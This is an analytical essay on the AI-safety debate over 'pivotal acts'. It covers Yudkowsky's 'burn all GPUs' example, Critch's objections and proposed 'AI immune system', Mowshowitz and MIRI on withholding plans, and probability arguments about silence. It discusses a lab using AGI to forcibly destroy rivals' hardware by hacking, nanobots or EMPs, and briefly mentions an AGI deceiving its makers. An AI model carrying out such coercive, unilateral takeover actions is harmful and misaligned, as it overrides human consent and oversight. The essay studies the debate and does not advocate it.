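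In the spring of 2026, lc argued in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that the last four years had gone better for Christiano's predictions than for Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected early AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine them in large projects alongside people. Yudkowsky had written that no pivotal act is weak enough for an AI to learn it through millions of cheap, safe attempts. According to lc, laboratories now train their models much as Christiano described, which widens the range of safe things that could make a large difference. He complained that the phrase "pivotal act" makes people overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help.

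One commenter on the essay argued that laboratories can't make a model much better in one field without improving it everywhere else, so a model good enough for serious alignment research would also be good at things nobody wants it to do. He added that current models are poor at conceptual research. Another commenter pointed to published work in which AIs had automated parts of safety research, and said he knew of no equally strong results for research that makes AI more capable. The first replied that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The evidence shows that AIs can do useful safety work at a level many people still regard as fairly safe, but not that enough of this work would stop a careless group, which is the subject of point 7.

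### Acts that need no AI

An act that people can do by themselves needs no machine power, so it scores 0 on the invented scale. It wouldn't count as a pivotal weak act, since Yudkowsky reserves that term for things people can't do yet. But it would undermine his argument just as much, because nobody would need a dangerous AI to prevent the disaster.

One commenter asked whether the United States government could bomb all advanced chip factories. Another answered "sort of", but asked how the government would keep enough legitimacy to continue, whether it would start a world war, whether AI research would stop or only go underground, and whether a world without strong computers would be better off. The first commenter pointed out that burning all GPUs does no better on any of these questions, and said that negotiated limits would be much better than bombs.

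Others thought that people had given up on talking too early. One thought there should be hundreds of requests, compromises and bargains with the leaders of AI laboratories before anyone concludes that the answer is nanobots. A reply listed the obstacles: the benefits of AI are large, there are many competitors in several countries, cheating is hard to detect, and nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous. A ban on making GPUs might be easier to verify, but chip makers would then join the opposition.

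When somebody in the discussion of Critch's post brought up human institutions that could deal with dangerous AGI projects, Yudkowsky scornfully called this obviously impossible in real life. He challenged people to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He wrote that this should be vastly simpler, and that if anybody managed the harder task he would change how he speaks of pivotal acts. This is a reasonable test of political ability, but a failure to ban one kind of research is limited evidence about whether another could be banned, particularly if governments come to see the second as a much greater threat to themselves.

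Christiano agreed that a ban on powerful AI would be a historically unusual success, but he thought its chances were much better than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. He argued that one would need to be extremely confident about how governments work to prefer a laboratory that seizes overwhelming power, and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about them. In 2026, lc went further and said that existing governments are perfectly able to prevent the development of AI for more than two years if they are serious about it. Training a leading model had become far more expensive since 2022, and it depended on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people.

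He cited Yudkowsky's own later work in support. According to a review in Lawfare, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares proposes suspending all efforts to make machines think. A worldwide suspension doesn't require AI. This doesn't quite contradict *AGI Ruin*, which already said the time limit would disappear if both hardware and software progress halted completely worldwide. Someone can believe that a halt would work but that governments won't agree to one.

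The answer therefore depends on which acts count as available. If they include anything that would work once enough governments agreed to it, a halt counts and P\* is 0. If they include only what one group could do on its own, a halt doesn't count. Yudkowsky had the second definition in mind in 2022 because he didn't expect governments to agree. That expectation is a judgement about politics, and the amount of power needed to burn GPUs isn't evidence for it.

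### What a failed search proves

Yudkowsky writes that pivotal weak acts aren't known, "and not for want of people looking for them". He also argues that we should expect the search to fail, because the act has to be too hard for people, who face opponents about as capable as themselves, yet easy enough for a harmless AI. On the invented scale, it has to lie above 0 and no higher than 30. He sees no reason why an act that changes the whole world should happen to fall in that range.

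Critch prefers a gradual process, but he quoted most of Yudkowsky's point 7 and said he believes it is correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, summarised the claim more cautiously, saying that all *known* pivotal acts of this kind require a powerful AGI. A failed search for a weaker act can directly support Mowshowitz's version. As one commenter remarked, it is hard to prove a negative, so Yudkowsky's claim that no such act exists needs more support than a failed search.

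The more likely a search was to find a weak act if one existed, the more strongly its failure suggests that none does. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a weak act exists. A failed search should lower that estimate to about 17% if the search had an 80% chance of finding an existing act, but only to about 44% if it had a 20% chance.

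There are reasons to put this search nearer the lower figure. The people who searched mostly came from a small community, and many of them assumed that one group would have to act quickly and alone. They also had to judge by argument whether a candidate would work, because nobody can test one. Christiano thinks he has named several useful things that fairly safe AIs could do, but Yudkowsky thinks none of them would stop a rival. So the record of failure consists partly of Yudkowsky's own verdicts, and people who reject those verdicts won't count the search as a failure.

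A laboratory that has to plan today can't rely on an act nobody has named, so for its purposes "none known" is nearly as bad as "none exists". But the difference matters a lot to people deciding whether to keep looking. At 17% or 44%, the search would still be worth a good deal of effort if the alternative is to align a dangerous AGI on the first attempt.

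## Why some writers kept their preferred plan unstated

A search for an easier pivotal act can also appear to fail because someone found one and kept quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this possibility in June 2022, in his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He wasn't convinced that every workable act is about as hard as burning all GPUs, and he saw no reason why people couldn't do the dangerous thinking themselves and carry out some act without an AGI. But if he had an idea he thought would work, he wrote, "I wouldn't write about it", and it certainly wouldn't be inside the Overton window. He therefore didn't consider the lack of a workable public proposal especially strong evidence that no such act exists.

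Mowshowitz was speaking conditionally, and little else in the reply suggests that he had such an idea. He said he didn't work in AI safety and lacked technical knowledge of it, and he hoped for a path that nobody had found yet. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Ngo in 2021 that he did have another act in mind.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Mowshowitz wrote elsewhere in the reply that people who find an answer might say nothing "for very good reasons", but he didn't list the reasons, and only some of them come up in the comments.

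Publication could ruin a plan that depends on surprise. One commenter said in passing that some proposals might be feasible only if nobody announces them. Chip owners who learn that a group intends to melt their GPUs can hide some of the chips, or ask a government to raid the group before it acts. Surprise matters much less for a plan to run fast copies of human researchers, although rivals who read about it might hurry.

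Another possible reason for silence is that someone else might read about the plan and attempt it badly. Nobody in these discussions says so outright. The closest is a remark in another thread that MIRI might be withholding a plan because of "infohazard concerns", meaning a fear that the information would do harm if it spread. The risk depends on who could carry out the act. Hardly any readers could attempt one that needs an aligned AGI, but Mowshowitz was talking about acts that people might manage without one, so this reason applies more to his hypothetical idea than to Yudkowsky's act.

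One reason the commenters discussed at length was that opponents could quote the plan. One commenter pointed out that no company could put burning all GPUs on its website as its official goal. If the public thought a group was seriously pursuing this and might come close, people would strongly oppose it, because they would have to accept several counterintuitive claims about AI to see why it might be justified. Opponents of alignment work could then use the post as evidence that supporters of the work discuss crazy and unethical ideas.

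The risk of giving opponents something frightening to quote can only partly explain why Yudkowsky withheld the act he preferred, since the example he published was already frightening. The explanation makes sense if he expected his preferred act to sound even worse, or if he wanted to be able to say truthfully that the published act was not his plan.

### A public list or a private panel

The commenter who raised these problems had started by asking why the forum had so little discussion of possible pivotal acts, when the whole strategy seemed to need one. They proposed a long public document analyzing the strengths and weaknesses of the 20 most common suggestions, with room for comments. One person might post a flawed idea that somebody else could turn into a great one.

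The same commenter suggested a private essay contest as an alternative. Entrants would describe an act and assess its feasibility, and a panel of experts trusted for their judgement and discretion would read the essays. The panel would publish the harmless ones that taught something, return the dangerous or unhelpful ones with a short explanation, and show the promising ones to people with the resources to pursue them.

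Without discussing either proposal, the reply asked why an act that safeguards humanity should cause a public relations problem, since it would surely have a rational explanation. The commenter agreed that people would see the justification in hindsight, but said the act would also have to seem acceptable to an ordinary member of the public, a police officer or a politician. They thought many acts would be adversarial, because stopping people from building AGI means stopping them from getting something they want. They thought an AI that persuaded everyone to stop might fit inside the Overton window, but anything resembling force would conflict with laws and social norms.

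Reviewing ideas in a private panel would give opponents less to quote, and the panel could catch mistakes the writer had missed. But someone who submitted a dangerous idea would still know it afterward, and would also have learned that experts took it seriously. If the panel passed promising ideas to rich or powerful people, a handful of reviewers would decide in private which attempts to change the world get support. People who dislike pivotal acts because a small group decides for everyone would dislike the panel for the same reason.

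Another forum participant couldn't see why human intelligence combined with a narrow AI shouldn't be enough for a pivotal act, and guessed that Yudkowsky had tried such combinations and found them unrealistic. They thought it might help if many more people tried the exercise and shared what they learned. This is less risky than publishing a workable plan, since people can often explain why a whole class of plans fails without revealing one that works.

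In the forum thread on melting GPUs, someone asked Yudkowsky whether he planned to reveal his preferred act to the people who would benefit from knowing it, perhaps privately or in some deniable way. They also asked whether the act had political problems similar to those of melting all GPUs. He doesn't appear to have answered either question there.

### How little silence tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a particular writer has a workable plan. The writer has published none. To see how much this tells the outsider, compare how likely the silence is in each case:

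P(silent | has a plan) / P(silent | has no plan)

A writer without a workable plan has none to publish, so the probability that they stay silent is 1. If writers with a plan would publish it 80% of the time, they would stay silent only 20% of the time, and silence is good evidence that a writer has no plan. An outsider who gave the writer a 10% chance of having a plan should lower that to about 2%. But if writers with a plan would keep quiet 95% of the time, the outsider should lower it only to about 9.5%.

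The likelihood ratio can't be greater than 1, so the experts' silence about a plan never makes it more likely that they have one. Mowshowitz's argument weakens the evidence against an easier act, but it doesn't provide evidence that one exists.

The same reasoning applies to the community's search for an easier act. In the earlier example, the search had an 80% chance of finding such an act if one existed, so its failure lowered the estimated probability that one exists from 50% to 17%. That calculation assumed that everyone who found an act would publish it. The table shows how the estimate changes if some of them would keep quiet.

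| Chance that a finder publishes | Chance that the public hears of an existing act | Estimate after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 44% |
| 5% | 4% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% |

Mowshowitz also thought that the people searching may share the same blind spots, in which case 80% is too high to begin with.

One participant in the discussion of Critch's post, however, openly favoured brain emulation, which appears on the Arbital list as uploading. They wanted thousands of copies of the best thinkers to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property.

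People have less reason to hide a fairly peaceful plan, because it is less frightening and depends less on surprise. If someone had found an easy one, others would probably have heard about it. Public silence is therefore better evidence that no one has found such a plan than that no one has found a violent or secret one.

### Nobody can check an unstated plan

An earlier thread on brain emulation shows what a plan gains from publication. One participant gave the standard objection that by the time anyone can run a human mind on a computer, AI will already have surpassed human ability. Another replied that a limited AI could design a factory to make extremely fast computers for the emulations, but thought getting it to do neuroscience well would be harder. A third suggested a system that learns to scan living tissue without damaging it, starting with tissue from outside the brain and moving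 on to increasingly complex animals before humans, and added that it would probably be too late once the hardware existed.

These few messages identified where emulation might fail and what somebody would have to invent, though they didn't settle whether it would work. One participant had also heard someone from MIRI argue that the plan was unworkable, but wasn't sure of the exact reasons. Without those reasons, no one in the thread could answer the objection or use it to improve the plan.

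Another participant there doubted that any workable act existed. They argued that if the approach could succeed, at least one example should look as if it had a chance, and they had never heard of one. The participant accepted that MIRI or others might believe they had a workable plan and be keeping the details private, but wrote that "as an outside observer" they had to assign some probability to that belief being self-delusion.

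People with a flawed plan can be just as confident as people with a good one, and both can sincerely say that they have something better in mind than melting GPUs. Suppose 100 people each believe they have a workable plan, and 10 of them are right. If they all keep quiet, an outsider can give each plan only a 10% chance of working. Suppose instead that they all publish, and critics find the fatal mistake in 80% of the bad plans but wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. Nine good plans and 18 bad ones survive, so the outsider can give each survivor a 33% chance. In addition, 72 people learn that their own plans are bad, which they may need to know even more than the outsider does.

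Mowshowitz, who also withheld plans, wrote that an AGI much smarter than humans could get people to do whatever it wanted if they merely read its text. He was very confident of this but didn't think it wise to explain why. He may have had a good reason, but he gave readers who doubted the claim no argument to evaluate.

Yudkowsky's readers sometimes didn't know which acts he meant. After he wrote that "all known pivotal acts" were outside the Overton window and would probably stay there, one reader asked what kind he had in mind, because they couldn't think of any.

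### MIRI's policy of not publishing research

MIRI adopted a formal secrecy policy in 2018, which readers might assume covered Yudkowsky's preferred act. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that MIRI's research could help other people build more powerful AI. The research was meant to clear up confusion about basic questions, such as what it means for a system to optimise something. He thought a new insight could turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on each number in a calculation. This limits errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Or the insight might be like probability theory, which can't recognise pictures of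 cats by itself but was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble.

Secrecy also helped the researchers think. They reported that they had more ideas in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nobody would share what they said. When they expected to publish, they tended to avoid ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet examined.

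None of these reasons is about stopping other groups, and Soares doesn't mention pivotal acts when he explains the policy. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) also describes it as a policy for the institute's research overall. The policy's wording could cover a plan for a pivotal act if the plan counted as a research result, but there is no evidence that MIRI applied it that way. When MIRI published the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, it said it had redacted nothing substantive except the names of people who didn't want to be cited. Yudkowsky therefore left the act out of his message himself.

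Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, reduce outside scientific feedback, and make it harder for donors to judge whether its work deserved support. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at the AI company OpenAI, called the step useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences of secrecy. Losing feedback matters even more for a pivotal act, because a group may get only one attempt at it, whereas researchers can correct a mistaken theory later.

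In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it now expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, and described candid communication as a way to bring important ideas into the Overton window. That makes it harder to defend withholding an act only because it is outside the window, though fears about surprise or imitation would still apply.

### Whether Yudkowsky has named the act since

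Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have said publicly which act he had in mind in 2021. The best-supported guess is human intelligence enhancement, which he has since recommended openly. When an interviewer asked what a pause in AI development would achieve, he said people wouldn't solve alignment in a few years and he would hope that human intelligence enhancement worked. Daniel Faggella later interviewed him for a podcast episode titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

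But this doesn't fit well with what he told Ngo. There he was describing a use for an AGI, and enhancement was the only good example on the revised Arbital list that didn't explicitly require one. He may have changed his mind about what is feasible, been thinking in 2021 of an AI that would help with enhancement, or meant something else.

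## Critch's objections and the reply that a frightening example is candid

Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, posted on LessWrong on 19 April 2022, that a group planning a pivotal act does harm long before it has an AI that could carry one out. He described an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* on 17 June. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* between those dates, so only the June post responds to it. Yudkowsky replied to Critch under both posts.

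### Who was joking

Critch had heard the same argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if other projects continued, so the first group with a safe AGI should use it to make weapons against those projects' hardware. The weapons might be nanotechnology that targets GPUs, or drones carrying small charges that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which disables electronics. Critch accepted the premises, with a small change of wording, but rejected the conclusion.

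Critch expected readers to ask whether these people were joking. At events for effective altruists and for the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong, he had often met people who said that a certain AI laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, they said that of course they didn't mean it. Critch assumed that some of them were exaggerating to make the conversation more fun, but he wanted people to joke like this less, because it could badly frighten listeners who didn't know it was a joke.

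At least a dozen others stood by what they had said. They told Critch that of course AGI laboratories should shut down other AGI laboratories, and should do it by force because otherwise nobody would.

This is good evidence that the position had real supporters, but weak evidence about how common it was. Critch named nobody, described the conversations from memory, and said he didn't think most people in these communities agreed with the argument. He may also have undercounted the believers, because someone who meant it but noticed his disapproval could say "of course I don't mean it", just as someone who had been joking would.

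The testimony is even weaker evidence of anyone's plans. People who think a laboratory should carry out a pivotal act don't necessarily work at one, and Critch wrote that the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold this view. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought that people who urge such acts on laboratories they can't influence might do harm with talk that nobody can act on.

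Critch did not say that Yudkowsky was one of the dozen, and Yudkowsky's use of the GPU example fits neither group, because he wasn't joking and he denied planning it before anyone had pressed him. Still, Critch wrote in June that he wasn't entirely sure whether a passage about burning GPUs in *AGI Ruin* was meant to encourage AGI teams to plan it, though "it could certainly be read that way". Yudkowsky's denial appears one numbered point earlier in the essay. Critch knew the field and had read the essay closely enough to quote it at length, so if he couldn't tell what the passage meant, a newcomer would have had little chance of working it out.

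### How a plan could do harm before anyone acts on it

Critch used "forcibly" to describe shutting down other projects by violating private property or norms of public communication, or by threatening to. A group could hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to destroy their hardware without directly hurting anyone. It could also flood the media with machine-written campaigns until competitors had to close, or demonstrate a frightening capability and then bargain.

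Critch asked readers to imagine hiring people for such a project. The staff would have to accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. They would bring it to their dealings with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well, and they might start to see a new employee who questioned the plan as someone who would betray it. If the team got hold of a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch thought it would then be hard to stop people from doing something rash.

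Rival laboratories would react too, because employees change jobs and news of the plan would eventually reach them. They would learn that a competitor was willing to invade their property, and they might fear being injured if an attack on their hardware went wrong. They would also see that whoever finished first could impose their own theory of how to make AI safe. Both would give them reasons to hurry and take more risks. In June, Critch added a worry for the chief executive of the company with the plan. Its employees are willing to break other people's boundaries for the greater good, so one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company itself.

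In an October 2022 comment on Soares's *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Greg Colbourn described how this could end. In his scenario, a team sees all the GPUs starting to melt, concludes that a rival has acted, and switches on its own AGI before it has finished aligning it. Colbourn compared this to mutually assured destruction between people who all mean well.

All of these harms are predictions, as Critch said. He knew of no successful laboratory with such a plan, so he had no case to observe. Commenters disputed the predictions in several ways.

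One thought that laboratories already had so many reasons to race that this intention would hardly matter. That may be true of how fast they work in ordinary years, but Colbourn's scenario concerns the last few days, when a team has to choose between testing its AGI further and using it at once. Fear of an attack could decide that choice even if money and prestige had driven the race until then.

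Another commenter suggested a norm that good people who happen to have an AI able to perform a pivotal act should perform it. He didn't think this would speed up the race, because good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get such an AI first, and bad people ignore norms. But his argument requires the laboratories to agree on who is good. Critch expected each laboratory to trust its own theory of safety, in which case a well-meaning rival with the wrong theory would look nearly as dangerous as a malicious one.

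A commenter on the June post argued that the group's initial attitude would be largely irrelevant, because an aligned AGI could talk the group out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. This argument doesn't account for the years before the AGI exists, when most of the harms on Critch's list would occur. Rivals also have no reason to feel safer just because the group threatening them may one day get good advice from an AGI they haven't seen.

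The most important objection came from a commenter whom Critch addressed as John. He complained that Critch had listed the problems with aiming for a unilateral act (one that a single group performs) without comparing them to the problems of getting the major governments to act together. John thought the unilateral route was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react to the intention.

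Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarm cuts a unilateral plan's chance of preventing extinction from 10% to 5%. If cooperation between governments has a 0.1% chance, the unilateral plan is still fifty times more likely to work. If cooperation has a 20% chance, it is the better choice even if the unilateral plan alarms nobody. The harms Critch described change which plan is better only if the two chances are fairly close. A reader therefore also has to know how likely cooperation is, and his April post gives no estimate.

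The calculation overstates the case for the unilateral plan in one respect by treating the two chances as independent. A commenter on the June post pointed out that if many people in AI safety support a pivotal act, decision makers will be less likely to trust and cooperate with any of them. A group that tries to act alone can therefore reduce the chance of cooperation for everyone else.

John was pessimistic about governments because they had failed to ban gain-of-function research on viruses. About a year later, he wrote in the same thread that he should lose some credit for this argument. There was still no ban on AI research and he didn't expect one, but the world had moved at least slightly closer to governments stopping it.

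### The tools and who should hold them

Critch agreed that somebody should be able to shut down a runaway AI. He supported what he called Idea A, that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. One example is non-nuclear EMPs that people can deploy quickly over a large area. He opposed Idea B, that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these tools.

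Critch had no objection in principle to destroying computers. He thought it much nicer than explosives or brainwashing campaigns, and suspected that this was why well-intentioned people ended up with Idea B. He objected to a company using an AGI to invade other people's property, because the AGI might be deceiving its makers or be misaligned in ways they don't understand, and because the plan would cause fear and racing in the meantime. His version is narrower than the GPU example because it targets particular computers in an emergency.

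Critch hoped that demonstrations would lead governments and other institutions to take up Idea A. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. Critch had originally called such efforts "legitimate". A commenter objected that this word blurs separate complaints, such as that a thing doesn't work, that a regulator hasn't approved it, or that somebody's boss won't allow it. He agreed and instead described them as efforts with "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is better because the two ideas differ in how many of the people affected have agreed.

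Several readers thought Critch had described a wish. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling someone a job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way of making the United Nations care. Yudkowsky called Critch's proposal a "fairytale" about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world.

Critch conceded that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet "from outside the universe", but said that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive. He presumably meant that someone outside the universe can predict that cooperation will fail without affecting the result, whereas people who work on AI safety help make the prediction true if they act on it.

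Critch and Yudkowsky both assumed that someone needs to shut down the remaining projects, but other readers questioned this. One suggested that the first group with a safe AGI could make people harder to kill, for instance by supplying vaccines against new viruses. The group could also deter other AIs by promising to shut down any that attacked, or help countries strike bargains that reduce conflict. To defend their assumption, Critch and Yudkowsky would both have to argue that attack is so much easier than defence that these measures would not be enough.

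One commenter tried to combine the two ideas. A research group would develop safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and keep a unilateral shutdown as a backup in case AGI was spreading and nobody was stopping it. The commenter admitted that everything would then depend on when to use the backup, and that the plan "could easily boil down to just Idea B". Rival laboratories would also have trouble telling the combined plan from Idea B, because a company that plans to destroy their hardware, even as a backup, has the intention Critch warned about.

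### Pivotal processes and the "AI immune system"

In June, Critch made clear that he did not object to large changes. He agreed that humanity needs to move off a dangerous path, and he called the safer state of the world a pivotal outcome. A pivotal act is one institution bringing about that outcome alone, while a pivotal process is many institutions each bringing about part of it.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of non-nuclear EMP emitters would also physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. If one company imposed all this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Alternatively, some states and companies could design and build the emitters while others installed them in their own territories. The emitters would be the same, but no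 country would be forced to have them.

Critch thought the process would be safer because it can happen in pieces and doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier in two respects, although getting many institutions to do something is usually harder than getting one to do it. Nobody would keep raising alarms about a group that wants to change the world by itself, and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like "villains", a term he took from John Wentworth, another writer on alignment. He did not predict that the process would succeed. Because the immune system would need far more detail and improvement before it could protect the world, he asked readers to assume that it would be enough.

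That request made his point about distribution easier to see, but it set aside the question Yudkowsky cared about most. A commenter fairly pointed out that the advantages of spreading the work among many institutions matter only if those institutions can actually achieve a good outcome that way.

### Yudkowsky's charge of vagueness

Yudkowsky replied to Critch's immune system proposal with hostile questions. He asked what "way more secure" means, how the "world global dictatorship" that runs the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refuse. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who oppose the plan, and who would control the drones. He then wrote, "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary." He explained that a proposal easily sounds less scary when its author is vague about both the thing itself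 and the path to it, and that nobody can tell whether Critch has a less scary proposal until he makes a less vague one. He recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which attacks political writing that hides violence behind abstract words.

Some of this is unfair. Critch did not propose a dictatorship or assassinations, and he mentioned that the emitters destroy equipment, which is the part most likely to alarm people. But his example leaves out how the system would find its targets and what would happen to countries that refused to join.

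Commenters who tried to fill in the first gap soon found problems. One considered four cases for a system that detects rogue AI. An imprecise system would shut down nearly every computer if it triggered easily, and could miss a rogue AI if it didn't. If a precise system was never updated, its designers would have to solve a very hard problem once and for all, without testing the system on newer AI. If it relied on updates to stay precise, a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supplied them.

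A participant who had built hardware and software systems for a living was less worried about hacking. He sketched a design in which a cluster of computers inspects internet traffic and sends encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a supervising machine, which accepts nothing else. Each computer also signals the supervising machine regularly, perhaps 100 times a second, so that it can detect a crash. People review every alert before anything fires. He concluded that an attacker could perhaps produce a false alert or suppress a real one, but that the system might fail more often because its method of recognising rogue AI wasn't good enough. He doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

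He was more troubled by the emitters. As far as he knew, a non-nuclear EMP device still relies on a chemical explosion, so he compared Critch's sentence to a plan for firing intercontinental missiles that had a footnote promising only a small blast. He asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and indicated that the rogue AI was in China or Russia. If those countries have agreed to host emitters, they may fire their own. If they haven't, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

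This supports Yudkowsky's charge. Once people ask who fires what at whom, the immune system sounds much more like the GPU example. But Critch can still say that a country which installs an emitter on its own territory and keeps control of it has consented, and that no AGI company needs to plan an attack on anyone. A country that refuses is a harder case. If others leave it alone, rogue AI can run there, and if they force it to join, the process becomes coercive.

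The difficulty grows as AI gets cheaper. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued under Soares's post that people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on an ordinary home computer. An immune system would then have to watch homes as well as data centres. Another commenter, aogara, expected governments and companies to keep a large lead over individuals, which would let them contain such an AI even after someone built it, by exposing its plans and denying it resources.

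Yudkowsky's questions are worth putting to his own example too.

| Question | Critch's "AI immune system" | Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" |
|---|---|---|
| What does it destroy? | Equipment that appears to be running rogue AI | Every GPU |
| Who runs it? | Several unnamed states and companies | One unnamed group with an AGI |
| How does it find its targets? | Critch doesn't say | Tiny machines search the whole Earth |
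| What happens to a country that resists? | Critch doesn't say | The example doesn't cover it, but when someone asked, Yudkowsky said the group could threaten governments |
| Who controls the people in charge? | Critch doesn't say | Yudkowsky doesn't say |

By Orwell's standard, "burn all GPUs" is plain about the destruction but leaves out the long campaign that would have to follow. The ten years of that campaign might well be scarier than the destruction itself. Yudkowsky did discuss the campaign when people asked him, but a reader who knows only the three words wouldn't guess that it was needed.

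### Stigma against talking about pivotal acts

Bensinger also replied to Critch's June post, and defended candour more broadly than Yudkowsky had. He thought humanity was endangering itself partly because everyone worries about staying inside the Overton window and adjusts what they say to fit. In his view, public discussion of AGI was mostly neither candid nor honest, and people consistently skewed it towards treating AGI as ordinary business. He therefore disliked anything that would label a large part of the possible strategies villainous and unfit to discuss.

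He welcomed pivotal processes as an addition, but gave four reasons not to consider only those. He guessed that something more local and sudden would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting all GPUs. The problem was already so hard that he didn't want to rule out any options. He also argued that plans with many steps and participants would make mistakes harder to spot, and that committees could delay a promising project until it was too late.

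Delay is also why Bensinger distrusted Critch's word "safer". An action can be called safe because it is unlikely to cause harm, or because harm from any source is unlikely to follow it. Bensinger's example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but much more harm followed because people couldn't get tested. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world, but somebody else becomes more likely to do it. Bensinger was glad to slow down the whole field, but he didn't want to slow down a careful laboratory once it was building its AGI, because he expected less careful ones to be faster already.

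His argument about stigma was meant to apply even to someone who shares most of Critch's views. Suppose that person thinks pivotal acts are probably unnecessary, but sees a 10% chance that humanity will need one. They also know that many people see pivotal acts as villainous. If they add to that stigma, they make humanity less prepared in the 10% of cases where it would need the act.

This is a real cost, but there may be a benefit in the other 90%. Let q be the chance that a pivotal act is necessary. Let y be the amount by which stigma lowers the chance of survival if it is, and x the amount by which stigma raises the chance of survival if it isn't, for example because laboratories fear one another less. Stigma then helps overall if

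(1 − q)x > qy

Suppose stigma subtracts 18 percentage points when an act is necessary. If the chance that an act is necessary (q) is 10%, stigma has to add more than 2 points in the other cases to be worthwhile. If q is 2%, the break-even gain is just under 0.4 points. Bensinger thought most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, so for him the stigma was plainly harmful. Someone with Critch's opinions about rival laboratories might think 2 points easy to gain.

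Critch also probably didn't want people to stop discussing the subject. He asked them to joke about it less and didn't want AGI companies to plan it, but he examined the argument in detail himself. He did write that people shouldn't advocate unilateral acts of this kind, and the word "villains" would probably discourage anyone about to admit to such views. In another comment, which the Effective Altruism Forum lists on *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, he agreed that people should be explicit about existential safety, meaning protection from catastrophes such as extinction, provided this didn't lead to "extremist actions". He linked to his April post to explain that condition.

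A participant who sided more with Critch told Bensinger that the wider world would view many pivotal acts with suspicion if it paid attention, but that on LessWrong the stigma was against gentler proposals. Many people there took the need for pivotal acts for granted and dismissed the alternatives as unworkable or too optimistic. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution at perhaps 2–5%, and he thought the term "pivotal act" narrowed people's thinking. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same 2–5% and proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously while saying how unlikely they thought it was.

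Bensinger was the participant who openly favoured an alternative to melting GPUs, in which emulations of the best thinkers would police AGI projects. He wanted people to look for acts that were less destructive than melting all GPUs and, more importantly in his view, easier to align.

When aogara discussed it with him that October, the proposal seemed "much more reasonable" to them than burning all GPUs. They still didn't understand how the emulations would find every dangerous project or what they would do to stop one. Yudkowsky had the same doubt about Critch's plan. Like others, aogara also doubted that emulation would arrive in time, since developing it would probably require experiments on human brains. Bensinger called the interventions "surgical", which sounds mild partly because he didn't say what they would involve if a government refused to close its laboratory.

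The evidence hardest to square with the candour argument also comes from aogara, who shared Bensinger's wish for more honest discussion and was very concerned that even people within AI safety had opinions they wouldn't share. Aogara disliked the term "pivotal act" because they associated it with one dramatic action that makes everyone safe forever, perhaps by coercion, and they said "burn all GPUs" exemplified the problem. They said they might be more open to other acts. This is one person's account, but for aogara, the example Yudkowsky chose in order to be frank had added to the stigma Bensinger wanted to remove.

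### Can someone be candid and still withhold the plan?

Yudkowsky is being candid about a class of acts when he says that anything able to stop all other AGI projects is frightening and that nobody should expect a polite version. He can say this honestly without naming the act he prefers, just as a surgeon can tell a patient that every available operation is dangerous before recommending one. If he had used a pleasant example while privately preferring something drastic, he would have misled people about what he supported. With the GPU example, they at least know that the act he has in mind is about as far outside the Overton window as the example is.

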